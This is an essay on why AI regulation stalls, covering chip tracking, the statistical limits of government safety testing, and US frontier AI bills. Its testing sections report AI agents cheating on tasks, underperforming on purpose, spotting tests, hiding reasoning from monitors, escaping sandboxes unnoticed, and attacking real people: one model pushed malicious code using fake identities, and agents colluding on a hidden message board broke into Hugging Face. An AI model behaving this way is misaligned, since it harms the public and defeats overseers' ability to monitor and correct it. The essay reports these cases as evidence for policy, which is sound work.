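In July 2024 the main obstacle was still partly technical. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) stated that it was not possible to know a chip's location or owner after export, and listed this as a research problem. Network researchers had been locating computers by timing their replies since at least 2004, but few had tried this on chips whose owners might be smugglers. No law gave companies a reason to try, and solving only the technical or only the legal problem would probably have changed little.

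By May 2025 engineers had demonstrated a basic version on Nvidia's H100 chips. The sponsors were right to that extent that the technology existed, but the demonstration did not show that it would work reliably across many countries. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated the feasibility of using the same checks to monitor treaties as high, but gave a timeline of two to four years and described the checks as relatively imprecise. Engineering was therefore an obstacle to meeting the original 180-day deadline, but not to passing a law with a longer one, which the sponsors offered within two months.

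From December 2025, politics seems to have been the main obstacle. Nvidia had announced a working product, and the House committee approved the bill with no opposing votes, yet it did not become law. There is better evidence that Nvidia's lobbying stopped the Gain AI Act than that it stopped this bill. The White House's priorities also mattered, because a government that wants more chips sold to China has less reason to track them. Chris Miller, who wrote a history of the chip industry, told Transformer that the administration had shifted towards protecting American firms' market share. The administration later allowed some sales to China of the H200, an advanced chip one generation behind Blackwell.

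Attention on Nvidia increased in November 2026, which made it harder for the company to oppose controls in public. The available technology did not change enough that month to explain the sudden progress. Like the Chatsworth rail crash, the scandal was a focusing event for work Congress had already started. Nvidia's experience with Fleet Intelligence probably also helped, since the company could not easily call a requirement infeasible while imposing something similar on its customers.

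If the law passes, the next constraint is likely to be state capacity. Suppose BIS monitored a million chips and 1 percent failed to reply in a given month. It would have to ask about 10,000 chips, most of them probably faulty, disconnected or under repair, and somebody would have to visit the data centres that gave poor answers. Location checks also cannot show who is using a chip. A chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company uses over the internet would pass every location test. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) describes a separate rule, which BIS announced on 16 November, for Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. Data centres that supply these companies with more than a set amount of computing power now need an American licence.

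## What government testers can find out about an AI model

A location check only has to establish where a chip is, and the speed of light limits the possible answers, but no law of physics similarly limits how an AI model may behave. A legislature could require every frontier model (one of the most capable at the time) to pass a safety test before release, but nobody knows how to design a test that only safe models would pass. This is the strongest argument that technology, rather than politics, holds AI regulation back.

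Governments test AI models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does similar work. How much their results prove depends on what a law requires them to show.

### Capability, tendency and safety

A law might require testers to show that a model can do something dangerous, that it tends to misbehave, or that it is safe. Testers can show that a model has a dangerous capability far more conclusively than they can show that it is safe.

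A capability test establishes the minimum a model can do. If the model completes a task even once, testers know it has the capability. In 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed one of the institute's simulated multi-step cyber attacks from start to finish, the second model to do so. A failure is weaker evidence, because the testers may have given the model poor instructions or too little computing time. When AISI raised the usual cap on computing power, its agents (models that work through a task on their own) solved harder tasks.

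Testers also have to check how a model got its result. AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). A model may also underperform on purpose, and GPT-6 Astra could do this undetected when OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring.

A tendency is harder to measure because it depends on circumstances. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed cases of sabotage, although two of the models often refused to do some of the work. The results are useful evidence, but they cover only one kind of misbehaviour in one job.

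A claim that a model is safe covers every situation in which people will use it, including those that no tester has imagined. For a time, developers could avoid this difficulty by arguing that a model was too weak to do serious harm, whatever its tendencies. In November 2024 AISI published a template for this argument about cyber attacks. The argument fails once a model can carry out the attack, and the developer then has to rely on weaker evidence about the model's tendencies and safeguards.

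### What a clean record proves

Suppose testers run a model n times, the runs are independent, and each has the same chance p of a serious failure. The chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The usual upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is approximately

p = 3/n

If a model completes a number of test runs without a failure, testers can estimate an upper bound on its failure rate by dividing three by the number of runs, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 runs without a failure, the bound is 1 percent. If the true rate were higher than that, testers would get 300 such runs in a row less than one time in 20.

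| Clean runs | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the test cannot show whether it is. A 1 percent bound on a serious failure is not very reassuring for a model that millions of people use every day.

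Some serious failures are much rarer than that. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which the company's Claude models might have reached the internet. The search found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, or about one in 47,000 transcripts. At that rate, a tester with 300 runs would have less than a 1 percent chance of seeing one. Anthropic later found a fourth incident among transcripts the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

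The average rate is also misleading. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, where the instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The failure rate was presumably well above one in 47,000 in those tests and may have been zero in most others. The rule of three gives a bound only for the conditions the testers sampled.

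### The July 2026 incident

AISI's own testing went wrong in a way that illustrates several of these problems. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute asked agents to solve a cyber security challenge on a simulated network. To measure the most the models could do, it gave them access to the open internet and switched off the filters that normally block misuse.

On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the system, and staff stopped every run within an hour. They then found that agents in 10 of 122 runs had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, beginning three days earlier. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

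Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs, or 21 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions, both in one of its 35 runs. Five other models took no such actions in the remaining 44 runs, an average of about nine runs each.

Nine clean runs are too few to show that those five models fail less often than Mythos 5. With nine clean runs, the exact 95 percent upper bound on a model's failure rate is about 28 percent, which is higher than the rate for Mythos 5. A model that failed as often as Mythos 5 would have about a 12 percent chance of completing nine runs without a failure.

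Even these calculations assume that the runs were independent, and some were not. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left. One failure had made others more likely, so the 43 runs provided less information than 43 independent trials would have.

AISI accepts part of the blame. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that the task had no permitted solution. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. But some agents behaved the same way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

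In October, AISI published a study of the causes, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recreated the test in simulation and examined Mythos 5's written reasoning. The model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

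A questionnaire about right and wrong would therefore have misled testers about what Mythos 5 would do. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to count misbehaviour in a simulation as important evidence, even though a developer could reasonably object that the model would have acted differently if it had known that the victims were real. The original incident supports this advice, because the victims in that case were real.

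### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may also behave better than it would in ordinary use. In 96 percent of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether someone was evaluating it, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news summary of AISI's latest findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

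The effect on the rule of three can be large. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, and suspects one in a share r of the runs. Only the other runs reveal how it behaves when it suspects nothing, so the bound becomes

p = 3 / (n × (1 − r))

With 300 clean runs and r at 0.96, just 12 runs are informative, and the bound rises from 1 percent to about 25 percent.

This calculation is pessimistic, because a model may consider whether a situation is a test without concluding that it is one, and may not change its behaviour even if it reaches that conclusion. But testers seldom know how much difference recognising a test makes. After the July incident, AISI and Anthropic both found that newer models attacked less often than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two disagreed about whether the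 cause was better training or more frequent recognition of the test. Either would produce the same improvement in the results, but only better training would make the models safer to release.

A larger budget would not solve this problem. It would pay for more test runs, which would lower the bound, but those runs add little if the model can tell all of them from real use.

### Watching a model while it works

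If tests before release are inconclusive, a developer can watch the model in use and stop it when it does something wrong. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers typically use one AI model to monitor another. The monitor reviews the other model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes while working. Monitorability is how well monitors can catch a particular system when it misbehaves.

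In December 2026 Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, reported that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". AISI had measured three of them, as 凤凰网科技 describes:

- **Reasoning without writing.** Researchers gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write down any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model had managed problems worth about six minutes. A monitor that reads the chain of thought cannot see reasoning that a model never writes.
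- **Control over what the model writes.** Newer models were better at leaving out specified content when researchers told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The test does not show how often models do this without instructions.
- **Escaping notice.** Researchers had models try to get out of simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what an agent can reach. The monitor saw only the agent's actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, against less than 15 percent for earlier models.

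The last result comes from tests of a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The 45 percent also excludes runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64 percent of all its runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of runs there. The newest model that AISI tested, which it identifies only by a code name, scored 32 percent on the same measure. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

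Outside research also supports the finding that unwritten reasoning has changed. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used a wider range of tasks and put the model's time horizon without written reasoning at roughly 15 to 40 minutes. Its researchers had earlier predicted, from data up to April 2026, that models would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined what makes models easier or harder to monitor through their written reasoning. The researchers could not measure this directly at every stage of training, so they used two indirect measures, how well a model reasons without writing and how well it controls what it writes. Models that were better at predicting text after their first stage of training also reasoned better without writing. Some architecture changes had the same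 effect. Later training by trial and reward, and training on text from other models, could increase control. The researchers call both measures imperfect but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

The research that produces better AI models also seems to weaken one of the main tools for overseeing them, so waiting for the technology to mature could leave regulators with weaker tools than they have now. This is unusual for a technical obstacle. The ozone treaty, for example, gave chemical companies a reason to develop substitutes, and their work made deeper cuts possible.

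The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that researchers can train models to write more informative reasoning, including models whose monitorability had already fallen. It is not yet clear how well the gains survive further training or deliberate attempts at evasion. Training also cannot guarantee that a monitor will draw the right conclusion, even from clear reasoning. OpenAI's researchers mention activations, the numbers a model computes as it works, as another possible source of evidence. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires a long chain of reasoning.

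### From missing tools to working laboratories

Before these findings, Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) had argued in *Position* that regulation was getting ahead of technology. They compared rules and official guidance in the European Union, the United States and China with what researchers could do, and found that governments were relying on tools that did not exist or did not work well.

Their examples covered every stage of a model's life. The EU's AI Act told developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols", but nobody had written evaluations for many risks. An American executive order required companies to report the training of large models, but the government could not verify whether someone was training one. There were also rules on labelling AI-generated content, but such content was hard to detect if it carried no hidden mark.

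Reuel and colleagues also worried about a shortage of AI experts in government. They cited figures showing that fewer than 1 percent of new American AI PhDs went into government, while more than 65 percent went into the private sector. As a warning of what can follow, they pointed to Boeing's 737 MAX. Engineers at the American aviation regulator did not fully understand the plane's flight-control software and wrongly classed it as low-risk before it contributed to two fatal crashes.

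Testers have built a good deal since then. AISI's published record of its work includes:

- Inspect, free software for running evaluations, which it released in April 2024;
- joint tests with its American counterpart of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 later that year;
- RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests for whether a model could copy itself and keep running without help;
- SandboxEscapeBench, a 2026 set of tests for whether agents can break out of a closed environment;
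- simulated networks for multi-step cyber attacks;
- attempts to defeat the internal monitors that frontier AI companies use.

Governments therefore now have some ways to test frontier models, but most of this progress concerns what models can do. The gap that Reuel and colleagues described has narrowed for dangerous capabilities and remains wide for safety. An international network of testing bodies was still working out best practice when it met in Seoul in July 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that researchers still lack basic measures of how far AI is automating AI research, including a count of attempts by AI systems to subvert it.

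### Money, staff and permission

Britain has put more effort into testing than most governments. AISI had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024 and now calls itself the world's largest government team researching AI safety and security. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, the government announced another £120 million ($161 million) for AISI in October 2026, and £100 million for a separate laboratory on AI and biological threats.

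Suppose each run of a difficult test cost $100, an invented figure. AISI could then afford about 1.6 million runs if it spent the entire $161 million on testing one model. If the model never failed, testers could put an upper limit of about two in a million on its failure rate. That result would be impressive if the runs resembled real use. But the institute has to spread its money over many models and risks, and it needs people to read the transcripts. It has released software that stops repeating a test once the result is precise enough, which saves computing power for the tests that need it.

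The July incident showed another limit on capacity, because for about two months an institute with money, experts and political support could not safely do part of its job. AISI paused its most dangerous cyber tests while it tightened control of internet access, added live monitoring and reviewed the design of its tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that several of the institute's teams worked on the changes with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI could resume most testing only at the start of October.

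Neither AISI nor CAISI can require companies to provide access to a model before release. Companies give access voluntarily and do not have to act on what the testers find, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out. American bills that would require outside testing are one attempt to change this.

GPT-6 Astra shows how the voluntary system works in practice. AISI tested the model before release and found it harder to monitor than its predecessors. OpenAI included AISI's review in its own published account of the model, along with its own tests, which had found the same problem, and went ahead with the release. The Stack quotes the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as saying that Astra had abilities that "could help it avoid detection by monitoring systems". OpenAI also extended its monitoring for misbehaviour to all outside use in which the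 model operates software tools, which takes considerable computing power. The public learned about a real weakness, but it is unclear how much difference AISI made, since OpenAI had found the weakness too. No official could have delayed the release if OpenAI's precautions had looked inadequate.

The main obstacle therefore depends on what a government wants from testing. A government that wants a certificate that a model is safe faces a technical problem that neither a new law nor a larger budget would solve. Testers already have much of what they need to find out before release whether any frontier model can carry out a serious cyber attack, and the main obstacle there is that a company can refuse to have its model tested.

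### What imperfect tests can support

A law could require extra safeguards when a test reveals a dangerous capability, without treating a clean result as permission to release the model. Such a rule would use tests for what they do well and would not depend on anyone proving that a model is safe, though a false alarm would still delay the developer and cost it money.

Disclosure is even less technically demanding. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that companies report five indicators, including whether outsiders can see a model's chain of thought and how faithfully that text reflects the model's reasoning. At least one leading developer already discloses each of the five, so the objection that disclosure is infeasible is weak. Because companies mostly evaluate themselves, the proposal also calls for an audit across developers by people with deeper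 access. The EU's AI Office already receives reports on monitorability under a code of practice, according to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026).

The case for incident reporting is even stronger, because the developer often has the only evidence. No outside tester could have found Anthropic's four incidents by running a few hundred trials, but the company could find them by searching its own records. Anthropic and AISI both chose to publish what had gone wrong, so a legal duty would matter most for organisations that would rather not publish.

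Reuel and colleagues, who wanted more effective regulation, warned that badly designed registration and disclosure requirements could burden research and favour large companies that can afford the paperwork. Access rules carry a more direct danger, because testers may need to run a model with its safeguards off to find out what it can do. In July 2026, a government laboratory exposed members of the public to an attack by doing this. A law that gives outside testers this access would also need to set security standards for them.

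## The attempt to require independent tests in United States law

American AI companies choose whether outsiders may test their models before release. Since 2024, legislators have tried to require some form of outside checks. California passed a law on frontier models only after its legislature dropped a requirement for yearly outside audits. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no general law on frontier models.

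### California's first bill

SB 1047, which the state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. Its final text gave developers four main duties:

1. Before training a model, they had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and make sure they could shut it down completely.
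2. Before releasing it, they had to assess whether it could cause or help to cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyber attacks on infrastructure. They could not release it if an unreasonable risk remained.
3. Every year from 2026, they had to hire an outside auditor to check that they were complying.
4. They had to report safety incidents to California's attorney general within 72 hours.

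Developers would still have run the safety tests themselves. The auditor would have checked whether they had followed the law and their own plans, which is much easier than showing that a model is safe.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that Congress, rather than individual states, should regulate the risks it addressed. Meta and others feared that the bill would harm open models, because a developer cannot control what happens to a model that anyone can download and alter. Several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, also objected. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, as did Elon Musk. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

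Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out models by size and could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

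A year later Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's next bill. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and also applies largely regardless of how customers use a model, so the objections in the veto message cannot fully explain the veto. The main difference was that SB 53 required less of companies than the vetoed bill.

### What the later state laws left out

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to replace much of the text with language close to California's law.

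| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on release if the risk is unreasonable | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut the model down | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
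| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

Penalties were much smaller in SB 53 than in SB 1047. A developer that had spent $1 billion on computing power for a model could have faced a $100 million penalty for its first serious violation of the earlier bill, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed banned unreasonably risky releases, but the ban was dropped in negotiations with Governor Hochul.

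An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed the requirement before the final vote. The law instead requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and disclose how far they used outside evaluators, and a company that used none can meet the disclosure requirement by saying so.

Illinois has since joined them. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) reports that the Illinois bill passed only weeks before a major federal proposal in June 2026. The states had the same testing methods as everyone else, so better technology does not explain why they acted first. They settled for requirements that companies could already meet.

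### Orders from two presidents

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to require developers to tell the federal government when they trained very large models and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump rescinded the order soon after returning to office in January 2025.

Republican leaders then tried to use preemption, the power of federal law to override state law, to stop the states from regulating AI. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that supporters tried again through that year's defence bill and failed.

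In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome could lose some federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so California's and New York's remained law.

The administration did want to see powerful models before release. *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, reports that earlier drafts of Trump's order of 2 June 2026 would have given the government access to certain frontier models for 90 days before release. The final order cut this to 30 days and expressly rejected mandatory licensing or advance approval. Federal agencies review new models only if the developers agree.

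The cut from 90 days to 30 suggests that some officials thought a longer review was workable. But 90 days is a long time when a leading model may have a successor within a few months, so a shorter period was reasonable. The review could have been shortened without making the arrangement voluntary.

### How the FRONTIER Act would work

Two days after Trump's order, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Besides catastrophic risks, it covered cybersecurity, the workforce, education, research and international cooperation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Its sponsors spent seven weeks revising the parts concerning the Commerce Department, according to Capitol Releases, and introduced them on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925.

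The bill sorts developers by size, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the government about critical safety incidents. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also need a public safety framework and a yearly outside audit. A "very large" one, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would need continuous assessment by an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department.

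The yearly auditor would check whether the company followed its own framework. The licensed verifier would also judge whether the framework and the company's precautions were good enough, and could see unredacted records at any time. SB 1047's auditors would have had a narrower task.

"Good enough" has a definition in the bill. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) asks whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how probable and how large each is. In symbols, a model passes if

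B > p × L

where B is the expected benefit, p is the chance of a catastrophe and L is the loss it would cause. With invented figures, a model with $5 billion in expected benefits and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion loss would pass, because the expected loss is only $1 billion. If the chance were 1 in 100, the expected loss would be $10 billion and the model would fail. Testers cannot reliably tell those two probabilities apart for a rare failure, so the verifier's answer would rest heavily on judgement.

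Under the bill, verifiers applying for a licence would propose their own testing methods. The department could revoke a licence if the methods became obsolete or if models the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. Fathom, which supports the bill, argues that competition among verifiers would improve testing methods faster than legislation could. But developers would choose their own verifiers, so verifiers would have a reason to be lenient in order to keep clients. To address this, the bill includes conflict-of-interest rules and would require GAO to report yearly on whether verifiers remain independent.

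If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only on a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, compared with $1 million a day for other violations.

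The remedy is weaker for dangers that are serious but not imminent. Verifiers would have a procedure for prescribing fixes, but the sponsors' summary describes no similar power for the secretary to order a particular repair. A financial penalty could still persuade a company to act, since one violation that continued for a year could cost $365 million, more than a fifth of the average annual revenue of a company just above the "very large" threshold.

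One of Newsom's objections also applies to the bill. The department could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, a developer may be able to build a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and the bill would not cover it.

The direct cost of an audit looks modest. Suppose an audit costs $10 million a year, again an invented figure. Over three years that would be at most 3 percent of what a large developer had spent on AI. The smallest property loss the bill counts as catastrophic is $1 billion, and the audit would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of a disaster that size by one percentage point. For a $100 billion disaster, a reduction of 0.01 percentage points would be enough. This estimate leaves out the cost of any delay to useful models, which could be much larger than the auditor's fee.

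### Three versions of a federal rule

On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The same day, the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

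Anthropic had been circulating its own bill, which Politico published in October. The Next Web reported that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the bill's wording on state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (July text) | SAFE AI Act (outline) | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Yearly audit, plus a licensed verifier for the largest developers | Outside review of companies' safety work | Evaluators, who need no licence |
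| Power to stop a model | Commerce Secretary, for imminent catastrophic risk | Emergency authority, for serious and immediate danger | Only if the government shows a court an imminent catastrophic risk |
| State laws | Overrides state rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports | States may go further | Overrides some |

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both allow the government to stop a model when a catastrophe is imminent. Under the FRONTIER Act the secretary can act at once and defend the order afterwards, while under Anthropic's draft the government would have to persuade a judge first. Requiring a judge's approval protects companies from a mistaken or politically motivated order, but it also delays the response to an emergency.

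Preemption divided people who otherwise wanted the same safeguards. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson calling preemption a "generational mistake". Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, argued that states had protected the public while Congress stalled. ARI had already started an advertising campaign in Trahan's state urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Obernolte and his Republican co-sponsors wanted to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

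The July bill narrowed the preemption to frontier transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and left in place state laws on children and on how businesses use AI. ARI still objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, and also complained that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The June draft had included protection against retaliation, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

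The FRONTIER Act requires more of companies on outside checks than California or New York does. A supporter of independent testing could reasonably accept the loss of state power in exchange. But Congress might later weaken the federal rule, or an administration might decline to enforce it, when the states could no longer step in. The bill partly guards against this by letting state attorneys general enforce the federal penalties.

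### The Hugging Face break-in and the autumn warnings

In July 2026, during a cyber security evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They appeared to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation calculated their scores.

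The FRONTIER Act was nearly ready by then, so the break-in cannot have caused it. But a backer quoted in Rep. Lori Trahan's July press release cited that week's escape from a developer's testing environment as a reason to pass the bill. According to the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill also gave companies 72 hours to report an incident, down from 15 days in the June draft. The sponsors may have chosen the shorter deadline before they heard about the attack. The new deadline would probably have applied to OpenAI, because the bill counts any loss of control over a frontier model as a critical incident, even if nobody is hurt.

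Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that co-sponsor Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models to the bill and have a committee take it up in September. That month, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still showed no progress beyond the original referral to two committees.

In September, executives and researchers at leading AI companies repeatedly warned about the technology. On the 16th, ten House members from both parties wrote to House leaders about "warning shots before true catastrophes occur" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). The same day, a coalition of advocacy groups sent the Senate a letter asking it to set binding standards, require independent audits and preserve strong state laws (ARI, 2026).

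The events had put frontier AI on the agenda and led to new bills, but most members of Congress left Washington that week to campaign without voting on any of them. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat and former technology executive, told the Associated Press that Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment" (ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026)). The attack on Hugging Face may not have been such a moment. The Chatsworth rail crash killed 25 people, whereas this attack was alarming mostly because of what a similar one might do to a hospital or a power grid.

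### Why the president and the speaker refused

Trump called the warnings a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy". Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes posts in which he said the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He added, "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!"

Governments can act against AI companies under existing law, and California sued OpenAI over the break-in on 16 November. But lawsuits mostly come after the harm, and no general federal law makes a developer show its safety records to an independent auditor before release. If the federal government already has enough power, as Trump claims, then it has chosen not to require testing.

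The House speaker, Mike Johnson, accepted that AI was serious but thought the fear of extinction was overstated. He said of the companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate", and added that they should slow down if they wanted to. He would not accept a moratorium because "we will lose our edge to China", which he said would have consequences for national security.

Johnson's argument is strong against a moratorium but much weaker against the FRONTIER Act, which, except during an emergency order, would let companies keep building while auditors checked their work. In relying on self-regulation, he also overlooks competition, since a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that does not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recognised this problem on a larger scale when he said he would accept a pause only if it was verifiable and "truly global", including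 China.

Some Republicans took a middle position. Senator Thom Tillis rejected the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to design its own rules first, some of which Congress could then write into law. SB 53 similarly makes companies publish and keep promises they largely write themselves.

### Public opinion, money and turf

A Quinnipiac poll found that 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74 percent did not trust the leaders of AI companies, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Public opposition was therefore not the obstacle, but the poll does not show legislators which bill people prefer, since someone who wants guardrails might support either the FRONTIER Act or the SAFE AI Act. A voter can also favour a rule without caring enough to vote against a politician who ignores it.

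The companies did not all oppose regulation, either. By September, Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk were all asking for more government oversight. NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic supported letting independent watchdogs assess how they develop AI. This is a change for OpenAI, which fought SB 1047 in 2024. Such support does not fit well with the simplest version of the theory that companies block safeguards they would have to pay for.

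More plausibly, companies now compete over the terms of regulation. Each would benefit from one national rule in place of many state ones, especially a rule it helped to write. The Republican congressman Thomas Massie accused technology executives of writing laws to regulate themselves and funding the politicians who pass them. "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," he wrote.

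OpenAI disclosed $1.76 million in federal lobbying spending for 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023, and Anthropic's total rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta, which lobbies on many other subjects, disclosed more than $24 million for 2024. Campaign donations are larger. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports Trump, according to filings. Leading the Future, a committee whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans, made Alex Bores, the author of the RAISE Act, its main target for defeat in 2026.

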